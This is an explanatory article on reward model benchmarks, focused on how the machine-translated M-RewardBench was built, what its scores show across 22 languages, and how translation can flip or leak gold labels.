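# Multilingual reward model benchmarks and the validity of translated test sets

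## What does a reward model benchmark measure, and what would make a translated one valid?

A reward model is trained to give an answer a score that stands in for human preference. Developers use these scores mainly to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimizer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers to a user's question. A language model can also be prompted to grade or compare answers, in which case it is called a judge. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) calls both reward models and judges "evaluators", a useful term when the difference doesn't matter.

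A language model trained on a reward model's scores learns the reward model's mistakes. Reward model benchmarks therefore measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Nearly all the early benchmarks were in English. M-RewardBench, the best-known benchmark for other languages, is largely a machine translation of an English one, so its value depends on what the English original measures and how much of that the translation preserves.

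### Three kinds of evaluator

Benchmarks usually compare three kinds. The classifier is the standard reward model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe: take a language model, replace its last layers with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

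exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

Only the difference between the two scores matters here. A score of 3 means nothing by itself.

The implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs. Afterwards one can read a reward off the language model's own probabilities:

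r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained model gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model from which training started, and β is a constant that regulates training. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The comparison then depends on which answer's probability grew by the larger factor during training. The reference model is essential. When Lambert and colleagues left it out, the average score of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct fell from 82.2% to 64.2%.

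The third kind is the judge, also called a generative reward model. It receives the prompt and the answers and writes a verdict or a grade, often with its reasoning. A judge takes more computation per item but needs no preference data.

### Scoring one item

A preference item consists of a prompt, one answer marked as better (chosen) and at least one marked as worse (rejected). The gold label is the benchmark's record of which answer is better. In an invented example, the prompt asks how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. The chosen answer is 1 hour 25 minutes and the rejected answer is 1 hour 35 minutes.

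Suppose a classifier gives the chosen answer 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3. The item counts as a win because the chosen answer scored higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 0.8 means a 69% probability that people prefer the chosen answer, but the benchmark would count a probability of 51% as the same win.

With an implicit model, the comparison uses log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −14.5 under the reference model to −12.0 after training, and the rejected answer's rises from −12.0 to −11.0, the gains are 2.5 and 1.0. This is also a win, even though the trained model still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability. For a judge, the item is a win if the verdict names the chosen answer.

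Pairwise accuracy is the share of two-answer items that end in a win. Guessing gives 50%. Some newer benchmarks use a best-of-N format instead, with one right answer among several. Add two more wrong answers to the train item and let the classifier score them 0.4 and 2.6. It now fails the item, because one wrong answer beats the right one. With four answers guessing gives only 25%, which leaves more room between a good evaluator and chance. (Best-of-N is also the name of a way to use an evaluator, in which a language model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.)

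### The English RewardBench

RewardBench appeared in March 2024 with 2,985 items. Until then, developers had mostly tested reward models on held-out human preference data, where annotators disagree so often that accuracy tops out at 60 to 70%. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs of responses in which one was better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. They assembled most pairs semi-automatically and then validated them by hand. The resulting labels often reflect correctness more than human preference.

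| Category | Items | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | Does what the prompt asks | Often polished, but subtly off target |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with one that only sounds harmful | Complies with the harmful request, or refuses the harmless one |
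| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct solution or working code | Wrong solution or code with a bug |

Most of this material comes from datasets older than the benchmark. The Chat items come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of open-ended conversation. Chat-Hard takes 37 closely matched pairs from MT-Bench and the other 419 items from LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs written to fool judges. Safety draws on XSTest and Do-Not-Answer, plus 200 refusal items from a dataset then in development at the Allen Institute for AI. In Reasoning, 447 mathematics items come from PRM800K and 984 programming items from HumanEvalPack, so a third of the benchmark tests whether a model can choose between working and broken code. The original overall score also included, at half weight, a fifth section of about 17,200 comparisons from earlier preference datasets. These comparisons are not counted in the 2,985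 items.

RewardBench's categories measure different things. Starling-RM-34B, one of the leading reward models of the time, scored 96.9% on Chat but 57.2% on Chat-Hard. On one LLMBar subset, where the rejected answer responds to a closely related prompt, it scored 31.3%. That is well below chance, which suggests that the model systematically prefers the wrong answer on these items. A single average would hide this. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 items, mostly with new prompts from real users and in a best-of-4 format, and models score about 20 points lower on it.

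### Why builders translate

Writing preference items from scratch is slow. For the linguistics part of MM-Eval, annotators trained in linguistics or language teaching compiled word lists from textbooks, dictionaries and educational websites, which yielded 450 items in six languages. Machine translation can translate thousands of items into dozens of languages with far less labour. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used it to translate RewardBench into 23 languages.

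They also point out that translation has a scientific advantage because it yields parallel items, meaning items with the same content in several languages. If an evaluator scores 85% on one set of English items and 75% on a different set of Korean ones, the Korean set may simply be harder. Parallel items make that explanation much weaker but don't rule it out, because translation can change an item's difficulty.

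Researchers still translate benchmarks and rely on translated ones. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, uses the 23 languages of M-RewardBench, adds Bengali and Kazakh, and uses Gemini-3-Pro as the translator. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, reports M-RewardBench scores as evidence that its own reward model and judges work across languages.

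### Four conditions for a valid translation

A benchmark is valid to the degree that its scores support the claims people make from them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of validity. Psychologists have worried about validity for longer, because they translate intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. The International Test Commission maintains standards for such translations, the *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests* (2nd edition, 2017). *Translating Tests* (Van de Vijver and Hambleton, 1996) sets out the principle behind an earlier version, that validity in one population does not carry over to another and the test's developers have to demonstrate it again. For preference items, this means showing that four conditions hold.

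The preference label must still be correct after translation. If translation makes the chosen answer worse than the rejected one, the benchmark penalizes evaluators that judge the pair correctly. This could easily happen with the RewardBench 2 instruction to answer without the letter "u", because a faithful translation of the chosen answer may well contain the letter, while a translation of a rejected answer may not. Flipped labels also lower the scores of better evaluators more. Suppose 5% of labels flip at random. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time will then score 86%, and one that is right 60% of the time will score 59%, so the measured gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 27. Random flips preserve the ranking of evaluators, but it may change if the flips are concentrated in one type of item.

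Translation must not make an item easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. Van de Vijver and Hambleton give an example from a comparison of Swedish and English pupils, in which a question asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which gives away the answer, the sea. Translation can also make an item harder by garbling it. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, write the total effect on a score as the sum of a gain from leftover English cues and a loss from distorted meaning. The two can cancel, so an unchanged average does not prove that the items are unchanged. Nobody can observe the sum directly, because it is defined relative to a naturally worded version of the same items, and no such version exists.

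How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. If translation makes the Hindi items slightly harder for every evaluator alike, the ranking of evaluators in Hindi may survive, but the gap between English and Hindi scores will partly reflect the translation. A lower Hindi score may mean that the evaluator is weaker in Hindi, which the benchmark should detect, or that the Hindi text is poor, and the score alone cannot show which. Van de Vijver and Hambleton's rule is that scores may be compared only as far as their equivalence has been established.

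The items must also cover what speakers of the language ask about and reward what they value, which psychologists call content validity. A correct translation can lack it entirely. One questionnaire on coping with stress contained the item "watched more television than usual", which researchers had to drop in a part of the Sahel without electricity. Differences in values are harder to spot. In China, being a good son or daughter involves a much wider range of behaviour than in most Western countries, so a translated Western questionnaire on the subject would miss part of it. Builders can delete unsuitable items, but this does not supply the missing ones, and Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues point out in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) that translation cannot add content that the source lacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models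 for LLM Alignment*, object to M-RewardBench on this ground, because it tests general abilities and not knowledge of particular cultures.

Finally, the scores must predict performance in use. A developer wants to know which evaluator will produce the better language model, or pick the better answers, in Turkish or Vietnamese. Labels, difficulty and coverage all affect how well a benchmark predicts this, but none of them guarantees it, and even in English scores are only loosely related to performance in use. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can produce markedly worse results when the reward model and the language model in training come from different model families, so the top scorer on a benchmark may be the wrong choice for a given project. Gureja and colleagues left open whether M-RewardBench scores predict performance in use. Son and colleagues later tested this on mathematics, and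 Zhang and colleagues on cultural tasks, and both found that the scores predicted performance poorly. Translation may not be the cause, since Son and colleagues got an equally weak result with the untranslated RewardBench.

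## How was M-RewardBench built, and what did it find?

Gureja and colleagues released M-RewardBench in October 2024 and presented it in July 2025 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. Most of the benchmark is a translation of RewardBench, with 2,869 items per language. In another 800 items, an evaluator picks the better of two translations.

### From one English set to 23 translated ones

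Gureja and colleagues translated the RewardBench items with Google Translate, which earlier comparisons had rated above other systems. Human reviewers then checked the output and removed items whose prompts contained several translation errors or depended on English, as requests for rhymes do. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also checked a sample of the labels.

M-RewardBench was translated by machine, and people then filtered the translations. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes every language in the benchmark as "fully professionally human-translated".

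| Category | Items in RewardBench | Items per language in M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 296 |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | 407 |
| Safety | 740 | 736 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 1,430 |
| Total | 2,985 | 2,869 |

Nearly all of the 116 missing items come from the two chat categories. Reasoning lost only one item, so mathematics and code now make up half of each language's set.

The published total is 66,787 items, which is 2,869 for each of 23 languages plus the 800 translation-judging items. But the benchmark's language list and results each have only 22 entries, probably because Chinese has one entry for two scripts, Simplified and Traditional, each with its own rating for available data. The total only works out if the two scripts count as separate languages. English isn't among the 23, although Zhou and colleagues reach the same number by adding English to the 22.

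The 22 languages belong to eight families, but 14 are Indo-European. All 22 are also listed as high- or mid-resource, meaning that a fair amount of training text is available in each. M-RewardBench therefore provides little evidence about how evaluators perform in languages such as Swahili or Khmer, where one would expect them to do worst.

### The translation-judging items

RewardBench has no translation items, so Gureja and colleagues took theirs from MAPLE, a dataset of human preferences between translations. MAPLE draws on the 2020 and 2021 test sets of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Each source text comes with five translations, which human translators rated on a scale from 1 to 6. The dataset covers translation between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions.

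Each of these four directions has 100 Easy and 100 Hard pairs. In an Easy pair, the chosen answer is the highest-rated translation and the rejected answer is the lowest-rated. For a Hard pair, Gureja and colleagues randomly drew two of the other three translations, on condition that their ratings were close, and used the higher-rated one as the chosen answer. They then put the source texts into prompts sampled from 31 templates to vary the wording of the request.

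The minimum rating gap is lower for Easy pairs (0.25) than for Hard ones (0.50). This doesn't make Easy pairs harder, because they use the best and worst of five translations, which are always at least as far apart as the two from the middle used for Hard pairs. The higher minimum for Hard pairs presumably excludes near-ties, where the label would be close to arbitrary.

The labels for these items come from human ratings of the same texts that the evaluator sees, so machine translation cannot have reversed them, as it could have in the rest of the benchmark. But the items cover only one skill and two languages besides English.

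GPT-4o did best with 82.5%, averaging 93% on Easy pairs and 72% on Hard ones. The ranking differs from that on the translated items: Eurus RM 7B, a classifier, rose from eleventh there to fourth, while Gemma 2 9B, used as a judge, fell from third to ninth. Most evaluators judged translations out of English more accurately than translations into it, except on the Hard German pairs, where the results were mixed. Each of these scores is based on 100 items, so a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and small differences between directions could easily be due to chance.

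### Scores in 2024

Gureja and colleagues published results for 23 evaluators: 14 judges, four classifiers and five implicit reward models. They used the same scoring method as the English RewardBench. The judges received their instructions in English, with a note giving the language of the question and the language to expect in the answers. The table gives the results for eight of the evaluators on the translated items.

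| Evaluator | Kind | Average | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5% | Persian, 81.9% | French, 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 81.1% | Korean, 79.2% | French and Portuguese, 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | 76.6% | Korean, 74.3% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2% | Hebrew, 64.0% | Spanish, 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | 75.5% | Korean, 73.2% | French, 77.6% |
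| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | 70.5% | Greek, 60.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1% | Persian, 57.5% | German, 73.6% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Classifier | 66.9% | Hindi, 56.3% | Portuguese, 75.2% |

Evaluators differ widely in how consistently they perform across languages, which their average scores don't show. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are within about three points of each other in all 22 languages. Tülu 2.5 13B RM averages 67%, but it scores 75% in Portuguese, which was respectable for the time, and only six points better than guessing in Hindi.

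Judges scored about 3 points lower on average in other languages than in English, and the worst of them lost 6, while classifiers and implicit models lost more than 8 on average and over 13 at worst. Gureja and colleagues suggest that classifiers and implicit models generalize less well across languages.

That may be right, but the groups also differ in size. All nine classifiers and implicit models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, whereas the judges include GPT-4o and a model with 104 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B is small and its scores vary very little across languages. Some of the judges' stability is also less impressive than it looks. Gemma 1.1 7B varies by less than four points across languages, but its average is 58%, which is so close to chance that its accuracy has little room to fall.

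Averaged over all 23 evaluators, scores range from 64% in Persian to 70% in Portuguese. (The paper's text gives Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8%, but Arabic is at 66% in the full results.) Gureja and colleagues found that evaluators tend to do better in languages with more training data and in those written in Latin or Cyrillic script. The effects of data and script are hard to separate. The four lowest-scoring languages, Persian, Hebrew, Hindi and Greek, use neither script, but the benchmark classes Persian and Hindi as high-resource. So a shortage of data, at least by this classification, does not explain the low scores by itself.

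Translation quality is another possible cause, since the same evaluators scored 1 to 3 points lower when a weaker system translated the items.

### Which items became harder

The next table breaks down the drop in score from English to the translated sets for the ten evaluators with the highest averages. Seven are judges, two are classifiers and one is an implicit model.

| Category | Average loss, all ten | Seven judges | Other three |
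|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.22 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 5.60 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.96 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.26 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The first column is as published, and the other two are averages of the losses published for each evaluator. The columns don't match exactly because the published averages differ by up to a quarter of a point from those calculated from the evaluators' own figures. The paper's text gives the Chat-Hard loss as 5.96, but its table lists that figure as the Safety loss.

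Three evaluators account for almost all of the overall loss on Chat, so the overall figure is misleading as evidence that ordinary conversation suffers most in translation. URM Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 2 13B DPO each lost more than 20 points on Chat, and BTRM Qwen 2 7B lost 10. None of the judges lost more than 3 points on Chat. For the judges, the difficult category was Chat-Hard, where Llama 3.1 70B lost almost 12 points. This makes some sense, since rejecting the wrong answers there depends on small differences in meaning.

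Reasoning scores fell least. Gureja and colleagues note that these items have answers that can be checked objectively. Two thirds of them are also programming items, and whether code has a bug doesn't depend much on the language of the question. A few evaluators scored higher in translation than in English, GPT-4 Turbo by 0.84 points on Reasoning and Llama 3 70B by 2.90 points on Safety. There is no obvious reason why translation should help, so differences of a point or two in a single category are probably not worth interpreting.

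### Does an evaluator make the same choices as in English?

An evaluator that scores 80% in English and 80% in Turkish may fail the same fifth of the items both times, or a completely different fifth. Accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, but parallel items can. Gureja and colleagues compared each evaluator's choices in a language with its own choices on the English originals, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic usually measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

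κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the evaluator makes the same choice in both languages, and p_e is the share expected if its choices in the two languages were unrelated. With 80% accuracy in both, p_e is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the evaluator makes exactly the same mistakes in Turkish as in English, p_o is 100% and kappa is 1. If it never gets the same item wrong in both languages, p_o is 60% and kappa is −0.25.

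No evaluator reached a kappa of 1, and the most accurate evaluators were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B had higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B (76.6% vs. 71.8%), but Llama 3 70B's choices in other languages matched its English choices more closely. High consistency alone doesn't show that an evaluator is good, since one that makes the same choices in every language gets a perfect kappa even if many of those choices are wrong.

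Gureja and colleagues also compared Indonesian with English item by item, across six judges. Many items showed weak or negative agreement. Most of the disagreement was in Chat, with less in Safety and Reasoning.

This is surprising at first, because the judges' accuracy barely fell in Chat. One explanation is that many choices changed, but in both directions, so the average stayed about the same. Kappa may also exaggerate the problem. If an evaluator is right 95% of the time in both languages, its choices would match on 90.5% of the items by chance, so an actual agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. Chat is easy for good evaluators, so this may explain some of its low kappas.

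A low kappa also doesn't show why an evaluator's judgments differ between languages. The evaluator may be less capable in Indonesian than in English, or the translation may have changed the item. If the translation changed which response is better, a good evaluator should change its judgment too, which will lower its kappa.

### What the correlation with English means

Evaluators that do well on the English RewardBench also do well on M-RewardBench. Across the evaluators that Gureja and colleagues tested, the Pearson correlation between the two scores is 0.92, which means a straight-line relationship with English scores accounts for about 85% of the variation in translated scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, is 0.89.

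The encouraging interpretation is that the ability to judge answers carries over between languages, so an evaluator that can spot a wrong step in an English proof can often spot it in a Czech one. Some later results fit this well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier used in *CroCo*, scored 88.2% on M-RewardBench after training only on English preferences, although its underlying language model was multilingual. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages and still found that they did best when the instructions and reasoning were in English, whatever the language of the item. If a judge reads a Hindi question but reasons in English, one would expect its Hindi and English scores to move together.

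A less encouraging interpretation is that the high correlation reflects how little the test changed more than it reflects multilingual ability. M-RewardBench has the same questions, pairs of answers and labels as the English RewardBench, and half of it is mathematics and code. Any quirk of RewardBench that favours one evaluator in English will probably favour it in 22 other languages as well. Any progress that developers have made by tuning their models to the kinds of items RewardBench contains will probably carry over too.

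Both are probably true to some extent, but we can't determine the proportion from the correlation. That would require items originally written in languages other than English.

The correlation also depends heavily on which evaluators are included. Scores in the original group ranged from 53% to 84%, and over a range that wide, almost any two sensible tests will agree on which evaluators are good and which are bad. Anugraha and colleagues list both scores for 23 more recent judges, and the Pearson correlation among these is even higher, at 0.98. Without the six judges that score below 80% on M-RewardBench, it drops to 0.81, which means English scores account for only about 65% of the variation.

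English results work better for ruling out weak evaluators than for picking the best one. R3-Qwen3-14B, which was trained only on English data, has the highest English score on that list, 91.0%, but comes seventh on M-RewardBench with 88.1%. The M-RewardBench leader is only about one point ahead of it, so the drop in rank reflects a small difference in score.

### Current use and recent scores

Researchers still report M-RewardBench scores for almost every new multilingual evaluator, and the scores have risen a good deal since 2024. The highest score in the table below is for DIBJudge, a judge that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained to ignore traces of machine translation (*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, 2026).

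| Evaluator | Kind | M-RewardBench | English RewardBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | Judge | 91.4% | 91.0% | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Judge | 90.8% | not reported | *CroCo* |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | Judge | 89.2% | 90.8% | Anugraha and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Judge | 89.1% | 90.3% | Anugraha and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 88.2% | not reported | *CroCo* |
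| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Judge | 88.1% | 88.8% | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |

GPT-4 Turbo had the best result of 2024, at 83.5%, but models with 4 billion parameters now score higher. The gap to English has shrunk to between one and two points for most strong judges, and DIBJudge scores slightly higher on the translated sets than on the English originals. These studies don't include the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so the best current score may well be higher.

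Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o at 85.8%, against 81.1% in the original results. This 4.7-point gap is larger than the one between first and last place in the table, and differences in prompts or model versions could explain it. Scores for open models seem more consistent. For the six that both Zhang and colleagues and Anugraha and colleagues tested, the two papers' scores for each model differ by at most 0.6 points. Even so, a safe comparison needs scores from the same paper.

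M-RewardBench has also been used for more than ranking. *CroCo* used it to weigh the verdicts of two judges that disagreed about whether preference training had brought a language model closer to a larger one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's verdicts indicated that it had in most languages, while Magistral-Small's indicated an improvement only in English. *CroCo* treated Magistral-Small's much lower M-RewardBench score, 78.9%, as a reason to doubt that model's verdicts outside English. This use of the benchmark is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a translated test, since the judges disagreed about responses to open-ended requests rather than pairs with a checkable answer.

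Anugraha and colleagues used M-RewardBench prompts to train a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, after removing overlaps with the tests they planned to run. This is a legitimate use, but training on these prompts means the model's own score as a judge on M-RewardBench would no longer be fair.

Zhou and colleagues used the parallel items to compare the absolute scores that evaluators give the same answer in different languages. They found that scores tend to be higher in languages with less training data. Accuracy cannot measure this difference. If an evaluator prefers the right answer in both English and Ukrainian, M-RewardBench counts both rankings as correct, even if the rejected Ukrainian answer scores much higher than its English original.

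## Does the right answer stay right after translation?

Every translated item in M-RewardBench inherits its gold label from the English original. For most items, no speaker of the language has checked that the chosen answer is still the better one.

Mistranslating a single number can make the right answer wrong. In the earlier train item, the chosen answer is 1 hour 25 minutes and the rejected answer is 1 hour 35 minutes. If the translation changes the arrival time from 16:05 to 16:15, the rejected answer becomes correct, which is called a label flip. If it changes the arrival time to 16:50, both answers are wrong and the label is meaningless.

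The clearest examples of translation changing which answer is correct come from other kinds of test, in which each question has one right answer. Translation can also change which response is better in a preference item, and for the same reasons.

### How labels flip

The simplest reason a right answer becomes wrong is a mistranslated key word. XNLI, a test in 15 languages, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one English item, "That was, that was a pretty scary day" contradicts "It was a relaxing day". Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) point out in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* that the Urdu version replaces "pretty scary" with a word for beautiful. A beautiful day can easily be relaxing, so a model that finds no contradiction is right, but it is marked wrong because the Urdu item keeps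 the English label. Professional translators produced this version, so machine translation isn't the only source of these errors.

Other words have several correct translations, and the translator picks one that doesn't fit the context. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a moral question whose answer, "Wrong", became "Faux" in French. "Faux" means factually false, so the question is no longer about morality. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) found a Ukrainian answer option in which the Roman numeral in "Only I" had become the pronoun "I".

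In mathematics, changing a quantity in translation is enough to make the original answer wrong. One Slovene translation that Thellmann and colleagues examined changes feet to metres, which invalidates the calculation. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a problem about vacant apartments whose Chinese translation omits a quantity. Every apartment is vacant in the Chinese version, so the right answer changes from 40 to 500. A model marked wrong on this item had correctly solved the translated problem.

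Translators also repair mistakes in the original. This is usually welcome, but it ruins an item that is about the mistake. CoLA is a set of English sentences with labels that mark them as grammatical or ungrammatical. Nyachhyon, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidating and Developing Benchmarking Datasets for the Nepali Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, translated it with GPT-4o-mini and found flips like these:

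| Ungrammatical English sentence | Problem in English | Nepali translation |
|---|---|---|
| "What did Bill buy potatoes and?" | The question word can't move out of "potatoes and what" | An ordinary question, roughly "Bill bought potatoes and what?" |
| "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" | "That" can't stand directly before the missing subject | A correct question, because Nepali lacks this restriction |
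| "many evidence was provided." | "Evidence" doesn't go with "many" | A correct sentence with an ordinary plural |

All three Nepali sentences are grammatical, so the inherited label is wrong for each of them. An ordinary quality check would probably miss this, because the error is visible only when a sentence is compared with its label. Nyachhyon and colleagues had native speakers review 1% of their translations for accuracy, fluency and cultural fit. They planned to retranslate if more than 10% of the sample was unacceptable, but never had to. A reviewer with these criteria could reasonably approve all three sentences in the table, since they are fluent and convey the intended meaning of the English.

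In a preference item, the rejected answer is often worse because it contains a mistake, and translation can fix that mistake. Gureja and colleagues removed one RewardBench item that asks for corrections to an English sentence with an unnecessary comma. If the translator leaves out the comma, there is nothing to correct. Items about English grammar are easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice when translation has made a clumsy rejected answer read as well as the chosen one.

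Grammar can also reveal the answer. In Winogrande, a test of common sense, a model must choose which of two things fills a blank. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, and the blank stands for the one that escapes damage. In an existing Ukrainian translation, the verb after the blank has a neuter ending. The Ukrainian word for bed is neuter and the word for blanket is feminine, so only "bed" fits. Yukhymenko and colleagues fixed this by writing the verb with all four possible endings.

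Some translations leak the answer more crudely, by putting it in the question. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that make models forget specific facts, had a question about a man's greatest fear. The first Chinese version asked about his greatest fear of death, which contains the answer. Leaks like these don't flip the label, but they let a model find the right answer without the ability the item is supposed to test. They therefore raise scores, whereas flips lower the scores of good models.

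### What native speakers found in M-RewardBench

Gureja and colleagues tested their labels by showing native speakers a prompt with its two answers in random order and asking which they preferred. They then calculated how often the speakers agreed with the gold label, before and after filtering and refining the benchmark.

| Language | Agreement before refinement | Agreement after refinement |
|---|---|---|
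| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Gureja and colleagues conclude that translation and filtering preserved the original preferences. Their final figures are encouraging, but they come partly from discussions with the annotators. Most disagreements concerned the Safety category, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, conferred with the annotators and updated the gold labels to match what the category is meant to test.

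It isn't clear whose labels changed, but the annotators probably changed theirs, because the gold label for a harmful request already favours the refusal. Either way, agreement naturally rises after the two sides discuss their differences, and that part of the rise isn't evidence about the translation. Removing badly translated items will also have raised agreement, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

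The agreement figures from before refinement are also hard to interpret, because they include disputes that have little to do with translation. Spanish started with the lowest agreement. If bad translations had caused most of the disagreement, we would expect Spanish to have started with the highest, because more training data exists for it than for Hindi or Indonesian.

Describing the Safety disputes as annotation errors also seems a little unfair to the annotators. Someone asked only for a preference may not share the convention that a refusal is better, or may not know that it applies. English speakers might well make the same choices.

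Three Indonesian items show how such disputes arise. They come from a separate exercise in which members of the research team, all native or expert speakers of Indonesian or Spanish, judged 50 randomly chosen items.

| Question, in English | Answer listed as chosen | Answer listed as rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best way to destroy my opponent in chess? | Gives advice on playing better | Refuses to help hurt or destroy anyone |
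| What happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills? | Refuses to discuss it | Warns of serious complications and death |
| How can I prepare valerian root or kava for my anxiety? | Refuses to give instructions | Gives general instructions |

These disputes are about when a model should refuse, and none depends on a mistranslated word. For the sleeping pills, one could reasonably defend either answer.

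The paper describes the examples in two incompatible ways. In the text, the Indonesian speaker disagreed with the English label, but in the caption, a reward model's choice differed from the speaker's. The chess item fits the caption better, since it's hard to imagine a person wanting a model to refuse a question about chess. If the caption is right, the examples show reward model errors rather than flipped labels. Gureja and colleagues nevertheless mention them as cases where preferences inverted between languages, and leave testing cultural preferences to later work.

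The check also covers only three languages and leaves out Persian, Hebrew and Greek, three of the four with the lowest scores. The sample was stratified, but its size is not given. The Spanish percentages would fit a sample of 50 items, with agreement on 40 before refinement and 49 after. If so, the true agreement after refinement could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

The most important thing missing is an English comparison. If English speakers agree with the original labels 95% of the time, 95% agreement in Indonesian means translation did no measurable harm. If they agree 99% of the time, translation may have damaged one label in 25.

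### How much disagreement comes from translation?

Work on XNLI shows how useful an English comparison is. The XNLI team had people relabel a sample, which recovered the original labels 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, and concluded that the translation had lost nothing. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test with native speakers of Hindi and Urdu, using 200 items per condition.

| Text | Original labels recovered |
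|---|---|
| English original | 90.5% |
| Hindi, professional translation | 66.5% |
| Hindi, Google Translate | 80% |
| Urdu, professional translation | 60% |
| Urdu, Google Translate | 71% |

Even in English, people failed to recover almost a tenth of the labels. They recovered 24 percentage points fewer with the professional Hindi translation and 10.5 points fewer with Google Translate. The samples contained different items, so each percentage is uncertain by several points, but a 24-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The French result clearly didn't generalize, so M-RewardBench's labels may be worse in its other languages than in the three its creators checked.

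Surprisingly, Google Translate did better than professionals. This makes M-RewardBench's use of machine translation look more reasonable, though even the labels for the machine-translated Urdu were much less reliable than the English ones. XNLI has three possible labels and many ambiguous items, so we can't infer from these percentages how many labels are wrong in M-RewardBench.

Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of 100 items from each of two translated tasks in *skLEP*, a set of Slovak language tests. Both tasks test whether one sentence follows from another, but the second also distinguishes contradiction from the absence of any logical relation. A native speaker relabelled the items, and a second annotator looked for the cause of each discrepancy.

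| Cause of discrepancy | First task, translated with DeepL | Second task, translated with MADLAD-400-3B |
|---|---|---|
| New annotator's mistake | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong label in the English original | 3 | 6 |
| Translation error | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 26 |

Of the 100 labels in the first task, 11 were in dispute, but only two of those disputes came from translation. In one, the English sentence was about police arresting a man suspected of stealing art in New York, but the Slovak translation made New York the place of the arrest. In the other, "Free Speech", a segment of an American news programme, was translated as the general idea of free expression. The second task had a weaker translator and more translation errors. In one of them, "Indian population", which referred to Native Americans, became the population of India.

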